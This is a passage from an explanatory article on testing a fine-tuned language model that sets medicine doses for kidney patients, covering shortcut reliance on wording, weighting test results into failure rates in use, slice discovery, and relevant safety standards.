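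The form score is useless for choosing between these models. Testing them on real kidney patients' cases exposes the model that gives everyone the usual dose. The model that relies on the phrase looks perfect until the pharmacy tests it on pairs, so a developer who stopped after the first three rows would choose it over the one that has mostly learned the rule.

The drop from 93% to 85% shows that the third model still depends partly on wording. The pharmacy could check which wordings cause the failures and add training examples that vary how the clearance is written.

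The two kinds of wrong dose also differ in seriousness. On the 300 pairs in their first wording, the third model gives 15 kidney patients a double dose and nine other patients half of what they need. Suppose another version gives five double doses and 30 half doses. It makes 35 errors instead of 24, but is the better choice if a double dose is more than about twice as harmful as a half dose. Pharmacists should decide how much more harmful it is before they see the results. Chang and colleagues likewise penalise a model more the further it understates a risk.

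### From a test score to a failure rate in use

The third model gets 4% of doses wrong across the pairs. That number doesn't estimate how often patients will get a wrong dose, because half of the test notes have a low clearance, compared with 0.3% in the pharmacy's work, and the pairs include deliberately difficult cases. Chang and colleagues likewise say their balanced set of readbacks should not be used to estimate error rates in live traffic or readiness for deployment.

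A balanced test measures what a model can do with each class. To estimate failures in use, the pharmacy has to weight each class by how often it occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this kind of reweighting for test cases whose mix doesn't match the conditions in which a system will operate:

$$\text{failure rate in use}=\sum_c \pi_c f_c$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in real work and $f_c$ is the model's failure rate on a representative sample of that class. The third model gave six of the 300 real kidney patients a double dose, or 2%. Multiplying this rate by their 0.3% share gives six double doses per 100,000 instructions. The Wilson interval for six failures in 300 runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, so the true rate could be from about three to 13 per 100,000 instructions.

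*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development can become common once enough people use a model. Even if all 300 kidney patients had got the right dose, the upper bound of 1% would still allow up to 30 double doses per million instructions.

These estimates hold only while new notes resemble the tested ones. Kaur points out that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption that connects the two. If another clinic joins and its doctors don't write "Renal patient", the model that relies on the phrase could give every kidney patient from that clinic a double dose, even if its results had been perfect until then. The pharmacy should keep checking kidney patients' doses after it starts using the model.

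### Finding classes that nobody labelled

All of this depends on knowing that kidney patients need separate testing. "Slice finding" is the search for groups on which a model does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a coherent group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin. The search should use held-out data, since a model may fit its training data almost perfectly.

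*BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that it is often hard to know the relevant groups beforehand. Clustering the pharmacy's notes by meaning alone might scatter those of the kidney patients. *AIA²* (2026) clusters examples by their meaning and by the model's loss and uncertainty together. High losses on the dose might then bring the kidney patients' notes together even if they involve several medicines.

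Human help can make the search more precise. In Zhang, Wald and colleagues' *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), an annotator checks whether selected errors share a pattern, and an algorithm uses the answers to choose which errors to show next. The method worked well on several groups of toxic comments with 2% to 10% of the labels that show which comments belong to the group.

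A search over many groups will also turn up bad results by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) gives an example in which a search returned a group with an error rate of 93%, defined by three properties of a text. The paper treats such groups as candidates that still need confirmation. If the pharmacy's model failed at random on 5% of notes and the pharmacy examined 1,000 groups of 20 notes each, about 16 groups would have a failure rate of 20% or more. The pharmacy should test any suspicious group again on new notes.

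Slice finding works poorly on very rare errors. A random test of 1,000 notes would contain about three double doses, too few to form a recognisable group, and the search works only if someone already knows the right doses. A pharmacist would probably do better to go through the drug labels and list every condition that changes a dose, such as pregnancy, old age or another medicine. A program could then count how often each condition occurs in the notes. The pharmacy could also compare the fine-tuned model's doses with the original model's and have a pharmacist review the disagreements.

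### What official guidance covers

Road-vehicle standards deal with rare hazards most directly. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 requires developers to test known hazardous scenarios, show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable, and monitor vehicles in use. A companion document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, calls for artificial edge cases to expose gaps in the data and the model. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes, however, that the document does not specify how to verify and quantify the results.

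Guidance for language models is less specific. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, covers how to run existing automated tests, but not how to build new ones or interpret results. NIST, the US standards institute, asked in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comments by the end of March 2026 on its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST also warns in its report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common analyses can confuse different notions of performance or misstate their uncertainty. We know of no official guidance that sets a minimum number of test cases or a pass mark for a rare, dangerous class in a language model.
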